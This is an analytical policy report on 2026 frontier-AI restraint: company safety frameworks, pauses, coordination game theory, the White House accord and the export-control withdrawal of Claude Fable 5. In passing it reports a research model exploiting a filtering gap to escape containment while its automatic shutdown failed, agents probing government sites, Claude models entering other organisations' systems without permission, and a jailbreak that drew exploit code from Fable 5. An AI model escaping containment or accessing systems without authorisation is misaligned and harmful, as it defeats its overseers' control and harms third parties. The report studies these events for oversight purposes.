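Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy tied each level of capability to safeguards that would keep risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic commits to those industry-wide measures only if others follow them too.

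Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones stop while the others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had prompted the change. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much.

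Both views have some merit. A promise that would take the safest company out of the race could well make the world less safe. But competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause was mainly meant to hold when competition made pausing difficult. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, with one company paused and others racing ahead, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before having to test it.

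OpenAI's promises changed in a similar way, but less. Its first framework, from December 2023, limited both development and deployment, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI could not release a model whose risk was above medium after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained critical. In April 2025, OpenAI began to allow the release of High models with sufficient safeguards and added the clause about competitors, but it kept the duty to halt development at Critical.

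That duty became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. The company then stopped much of its work on Astra, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that some training and evaluation continued under stricter security.

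Whether this kept the promise depends on how one reads it. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate standards, and the company could argue that it did so within days. It could also argue that failing to rule out a capability is different from finding it. But a reader who took "halt further development" at face value would have expected a complete stop. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. GPT-6 Astra was available to the public by autumn.

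### Who inside the company can stop a model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on a risk report. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. Anthropic created the trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, so that people without a financial stake would have some control.

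The trust has little direct power over a particular model. It can demand an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers. Anthropic needs the consent of both the trust and the board when it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those of competitors. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer can proceed without the trust's consent. The board consults the trust before approving changes to the policy, but the trust cannot veto them.

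That special rule is well chosen, because nearly everyone in a race can argue that "others are just as dangerous." But the rule applies only if the comparison with others plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the officer give the report its final review, so they probably have much influence over whether the comparison plays that role.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them. The Safety and Security Committee sits above both. It gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the conversion after OpenAI made commitments about how it would be run.

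Under these undertakings, the committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's power is probably the strongest internal check at any of the five developers, since OpenAI's managers can't remove it by editing a policy. It explicitly covers release, but it is less clear that the committee could stop a training run or internal use, where the Hugging Face intrusion happened.

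The other three developers leave the decision with management. Google DeepMind sends its plans for dangerous models to internal safety councils, and a leadership team at Meta approves a release or asks for more tests and safeguards. xAI's framework makes named owners responsible for particular risks. None of the three gives a body outside management power comparable to that of OpenAI's committee.

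In an emergency, the most important person may be whoever is on call. Since August, OpenAI has aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying behaviour. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't.

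### When developers have held back

There were at least six cases of restraint in 2026.

| What the developer held back | When and for how long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April, with no fixed end | Use by Anthropic and selected partners |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Other research; some smaller-scale training |
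| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Announced 25 September; training resumed 1 October | Work outside these categories |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Research |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model, announced 30 November | Research with older models |
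| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced in November, until its misuse filters improve | Training and internal use |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Anthropic had not anticipated this danger in its policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, so management made the decision without a rule requiring it. By 10 June the company was offering a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which it soon had to withdraw temporarily on government orders.

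OpenAI first paused in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, which Altman described as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave it time to test its defences by attacking them and to extend its monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

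These precautions take a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a job takes about 20% as much computation as the job itself, so a job that needs 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more for monitoring. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that computation for research.

The new defences soon failed. On 20 September, a research model trying to answer a question found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

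OpenAI announced a second pause five days after the escape. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected that it would need to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to start over. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the new test environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

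OpenAI paused twice in about three months, though no law required it to and pausing meant real sacrifices. But both times it paused only after a model had escaped. The second pause was also short, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that the new safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's November delay was different because the company acted before anything had gone wrong. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation of models, and denied that any incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Anthropic would extend the delay if it needed more time, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

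One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so damaging that an employee would probably reveal it. That is some reassurance, but it would be better if outsiders could inspect the company's training schedule. The evaluators Anthropic now hosts might eventually be able to do so.

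### How much time the November measures buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the estimate using a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The group compares when a capability arrives with and without a policy, and takes the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions.

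The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep improving its algorithms and data during the wait. The run that starts in January can therefore use better methods than one started in November. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given researchers if it had arrived sooner.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Having it 42 days late would then cost:

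42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of research

If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set research back 21 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much better each model is at research than the one before it. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to each new model. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

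That delay is more than twice as long as the wait, because slower research delays the next model, which is then late to help develop the one after it. The delay is still modest because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts probably overstate the effect of Anthropic's measure, since Lifland's calculation for a longer wait covered every incremental improvement, whereas Anthropic's experiment covers only models that advance the frontier.

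Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a product that reaches customers six weeks late can lose a lot of business even if the company's research has barely slowed. The delay does very little to slow the frontier, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks of work on those could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

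### Three weaknesses and the "race to the top"

The most obvious weakness of a self-imposed limit is that the company can change it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy so that its next security standard, ASL-3, no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It applied that standard for the first time eight days later. Anthropic may have been right that the main danger was many users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. But relaxing a standard so soon before applying it invites suspicion, even if the old standard was wrong.

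Some revisions to a developer's rules are improvements. Anthropic used to require a full assessment every three months, and found that this forced its staff to repeat tests when they should have been developing better ones. Requiring outside approval for changes would also slow down good revisions.

The company also judges itself. OpenAI decided what "cannot rule out" meant for Astra, and Anthropic will decide whether AI has doubled its rate of progress. The people making these judgements may be sincere, but they work for companies that lose money if the answer is yes. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by giving at least 200 employees the full risk reports, letting staff report violations anonymously, and having an outside firm check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. That check doesn't cover whether the decisions were right.

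The third weakness is that a company that stops takes all the losses, while everyone shares the benefit. Amodei's reply is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good practice attracts talented people and customers, and its rivals then copy the practice to compete. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do.

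The history of safety frameworks partly supports this. Within two years of Anthropic's first policy, the other four companies had published one too, although governments were pressing them to. But weaker terms can also spread. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic made its duty to pause depend on competitors. Recruits may well favor a company that publishes a framework, but it is less clear that they would favor one that falls six months behind.

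Amodei admits that a company in the lead can pull the others along more effectively but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the strategy therefore does more harm than good. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices, and that even the best practices are still badly inadequate.

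Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This promise is much weaker than it may appear, because a company could put the chance of disaster at one in five and still continue if it expects its rivals to do worse. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends this reasoning with an example. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance when another company does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake.

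The example assumes that stopping has no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that a halt might lead to a coordinated slowdown with a 95% chance of going well, and that otherwise the chance is 60%. If p is the probability that others join in, halting is better when:

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

By this calculation, a company should stop only if p, the chance that its rivals will follow, is more than about 57%. A company that thinks its rivals are unlikely to follow will keep going, and each rival can reason the same way. Each can sincerely believe it is the most careful, though they can't all be right. Better intentions inside one company won't change the result much, but a credible commitment from the others would, because it would raise p.

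## How developers can bind themselves together

A company that would welcome a limit on the whole industry may still refuse to adopt it alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that companies A and B each decide whether to keep to a limit or race ahead. Each cell below uses invented numbers to show how good the result is for A, then for B, counting profit, safety and anything else they care about.

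| | B keeps the limit | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the limit | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If developer B keeps the limit, developer A gets 10 by racing and 8 by keeping it too. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2 by keeping the limit. A does better by racing, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 5, though each would get 8 if both kept the limit.

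The 2 represents a company that slows down alone and loses customers, staff and investors to its rival. Investors have a lot at stake. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the story of AI's growth.

Some executives may value the outcomes differently. If A's managers thought that racing ahead could end in disaster, they might value racing alone at 7 instead of 10. A would then prefer to do whatever B does, keeping the limit if B keeps it (8 against 7) and racing if B races (5 against 2). Two companies with these preferences need reassurance that the other will keep the limit more than they need the threat of punishment. But neither can be sure what the other believes, and a company that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to sound worried even if it isn't.

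### Penalties, visibility and a third party

One way to change the outcome is to make racing expensive. If a company that races must pay a penalty F, keeping the limit is better when:

10 − F < 8, so F > 2, if the rival keeps the limit

5 − F < 2, so F > 3, if the rival races

A penalty of 2.5 would keep both companies to an agreement once they had joined, but neither would want to join first. A penalty above 3 would also make each company willing to join first. If only half of all breaches are detected, the penalty has to be above 6 to have the same effect.

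Companies can also punish each other, because they compete over one generation of models after another. Suppose A keeps the limit until it catches B racing, and then races for good. B gains 2 in the generation in which it cheats and loses 3 in every later one. If d is the chance that there will be another generation worth competing over, B has no reason to cheat when:

2 ≤ 3d + 3d² + 3d³ + … = 3d / (1 − d), so d ≥ 0.4

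This assumes that A notices at once. If A takes three generations to notice, B collects the extra 2 three times, and d has to be at least 0.74. Agreements are therefore much easier to keep when companies can inspect one another's laboratories or trust somebody who does.

This calculation is also why waiting is risky. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research and leave everyone else behind has little to fear from later retaliation, so its d is low. An agreement that depends on retaliation will probably be weakest when the danger seems closest.

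A third party can remove the risk of going first. Each company signs a contract with an outside body, and the contract takes effect only when all of them have signed. If B refuses, A is free to race and gets 5 instead of 2, so A loses nothing by signing first. The outside body can also run the tests and collect the penalties. Anthropic's June conditions for supporting a pause amount to a request for such a contract. The drawback is that any one company can block the deal for everyone by refusing to sign.

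### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out a detailed scheme of this kind in five steps. Under it, a pause starts only when a model fails a test, and this can happen many times. The Future of Life Institute's letter that year instead asked for a pause of fixed length, starting immediately.

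1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Ideally a third party oversees this.
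5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

The scheme does not define how dangerous a capability must be or which models count as "similar". OpenAI's partial halt to work on Astra in August 2026, which was roughly step 2, shows why these definitions matter. Under step 3, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on any similar model, and they would surely have argued about whether theirs were similar.

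Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces a pause | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody; whistleblowers and public pressure help | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
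| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They think the law should eventually require pauses, but consider the mutual auditor the best compromise until then. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and could warn the other companies without the companies having to talk to each other. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Having companies inspect one another was among the least popular ideas in the survey.

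The companies would have to give that auditor power over billions of dollars of revenue. Each could hire its own auditor, but then the thresholds would differ, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test because it would stop the leaders. A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to protect its position. Alaga and Schuett hope that transparent tests and whistleblowers would make this too risky.

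Contracts are also hard to enforce, because a company can often break one and pay the penalty. A $1 billion fine would be less than 0.1% of the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off any customer that ignores a pause. Cutting off cloud access would work poorly against Google, Meta or xAI, which run their own data centres.

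Developers could also train a model to pass the tests without making it safe, or show the auditor one version and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 was not the one that OpenAI released. Keeping the test questions secret would help with the first problem. An auditor could address the second by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights, though developers keep updating their models after release.

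In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the risk that China would catch up during a pause. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to hold back Chinese companies, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The last reason is now much less convincing, since Axios describes Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap. A short pause would still give a rival little time to catch up, but if a scheme can be triggered repeatedly, its pauses might add up to a long one.

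### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to stop developing or selling a product looks a lot like the behaviour competition law exists to prevent. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not excuse an anticompetitive agreement because it serves a good cause. The Supreme Court took that view in 1978, when it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

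The EU's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It allows exceptions, but one condition is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, which may be hard to show for a pause in development.

Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Each company could promise to pause without discussing it with the others. Companies could warn each other about a dangerous capability without mentioning their plans, or leave the warning to an auditor. They should not restrict prices or output in ways that let them profit, and should not retaliate against companies that stay out.

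These precautions would weaken the agreement. In the two-company example, A and B keep to the limit because each can see what the other is doing and will respond if it cheats. This monitoring and response also attract the most legal suspicion, which is a strong reason to prefer a mutual auditor or a statute to a direct deal between companies.

American companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less general guidance.

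The Defense Production Act may also offer an exemption. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, broadly defined, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A pause in AI training would be a much less familiar use.

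A president's approval does not by itself protect the companies, because states and private parties can also sue under the Sherman Act. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general have urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competitive pressure. Those officials might well challenge a private agreement to slow down.

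### The Seoul commitments

Companies have found it easier to agree on procedures than on limits. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included all five frontier developers discussed in the previous section and Zhipu AI of China. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

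The companies did fairly well at keeping the promise to publish. About a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025. Meta's came out just before the Paris summit, while xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks.

The promise to stop has fared worse. xAI's framework contains no duty to halt, and Anthropic now makes its duty depend on what its competitors do. The Seoul commitments let each company write its own thresholds and set no penalty, so a company could weaken its promise by revising its framework.

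### The September call

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposed three steps (summarised in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). First, AI companies would bring in outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The second step most clearly requires rivals to bind themselves together.

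Chen reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. Such support from direct competitors is impressive, but an endorsement is easy to give, and the companies' actions afterwards varied.

Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators, and in November it delayed its next pretraining run and adopted the 14-day wait. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in late September, but it did so because a model had escaped. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman told CNBC on 29 September. He also said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Pachocki's later proposal for common limits on perplexity comes closer to Amodei's middle step. Google and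 xAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia in signing an agreement at the White House 17 days after the call.

### The White House accord

President Trump calls that agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He signed it on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The agreement is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its terms, which are mainly four "layers of controls and audits".

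| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results are too dangerous |
| Internal checking | To have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How independent the team is |
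| Outside assessment | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | What the auditor may see, and who reads its findings besides the board |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the committee can stop a model |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards as models improve. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

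The accord has some substance. Its first layer covers training as well as release, so it applies to the kind of internal test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, including four in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The board committee could matter most at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose safety frameworks leave the main decisions to management.

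But the accord contains no capability threshold, deadline or penalty, and a company could comply fully while training its next model as fast as it liked. Competition law may be part of the reason for these omissions, because promising to audit one's own models is much safer legally than promising rivals to hold them back. The Seoul commitments did require thresholds and set a date, but unlike the accord, they did not require an outside auditor or a board committee.

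Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the terms give the companies little means of doing so, because each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, and rivals learn nothing about whether the company is keeping its promises. The accord would therefore hardly change the payoffs in the two-company example.

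Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, and said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Such a committee could become the missing third party if it had access to the companies and some power over them. Federal penalties looked unlikely, though, because Trump had promised earlier that day not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

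David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

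Critics of the accord mostly object to who is in charge. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues for backing the accord with binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the AI race.

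Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in accreditation rules. But the question is a good one, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits can choose and replace it.

Chen reports a different worry, that the largest laboratories will write rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. The four layers would be expensive for a start-up if Congress required them of everyone. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

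The White House announced on 4 December that AI companies had committed to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). If these are the standards promised in September, the accord now has its first deadline. The standards would do more to solve the first-mover problem if they required every company to run the same tests and share the results with the others.

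Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, along with Microsoft and others, have also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which are likewise voluntary. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces these ten principles to a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted them to encourage "human-centred" AI.

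## How the US government can stop a model under existing powers

The federal government already had some strong powers over AI companies before the White House accord, which gave it no new power over the companies that signed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. It used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

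### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

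The government learned of Amazon's report, and on Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, to whom the order did not apply.

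| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of cyber-defence partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others |

### Whether using a model is an export

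Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

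Neither ground fits the case well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, whatever their purpose. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. The 2018 act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had done either.

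A more basic problem is that customers never receive the model. They send a prompt and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules unless technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS doesn't have that authority now.

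The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by asking it many questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this reply weak. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology or source code can count as an export to that person's country. The regulations make an exception for object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make Fable 5's answers exports.

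The department's position is stronger on access by Anthropic's own staff. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, so the rules probably allow the department to bar foreign employees from the weights. Such an order could seriously disrupt research at a company with many foreign researchers, but it would not stop American employees from training or using the model.

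### What the government feared and how Anthropic answered

The administration said it feared that hostile actors would "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards, and use them for attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company thought it was unreasonable to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users over this, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier release in the industry.

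Anthropic later tried the task from Amazon's report on at least eight other models. All of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others can repeat a test like this. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

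The government may have had other reasons. Administration officials thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency,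 unless the government knew something it has not disclosed.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, citing Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

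Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping them.

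The government imposed these controls much faster than it removed them. Kessler explained that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The models went offline the same evening, but the first customers to regain Mythos 5 waited two weeks, and Fable 5's users waited more than 18 days.

The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules of judicial review, so a company challenging one generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that officials had exceeded their powers. The controls ended a week later, so a court had almost no time to rule while they were in force.

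*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis is still doubtful, but it has probably changed how developers behave. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now understand that if they avoid the voluntary route, the bureau can restrict who receives their models. Disobeying an export control order can be a crime, so most companies will comply before they challenge it.

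### The executive order of 2 June

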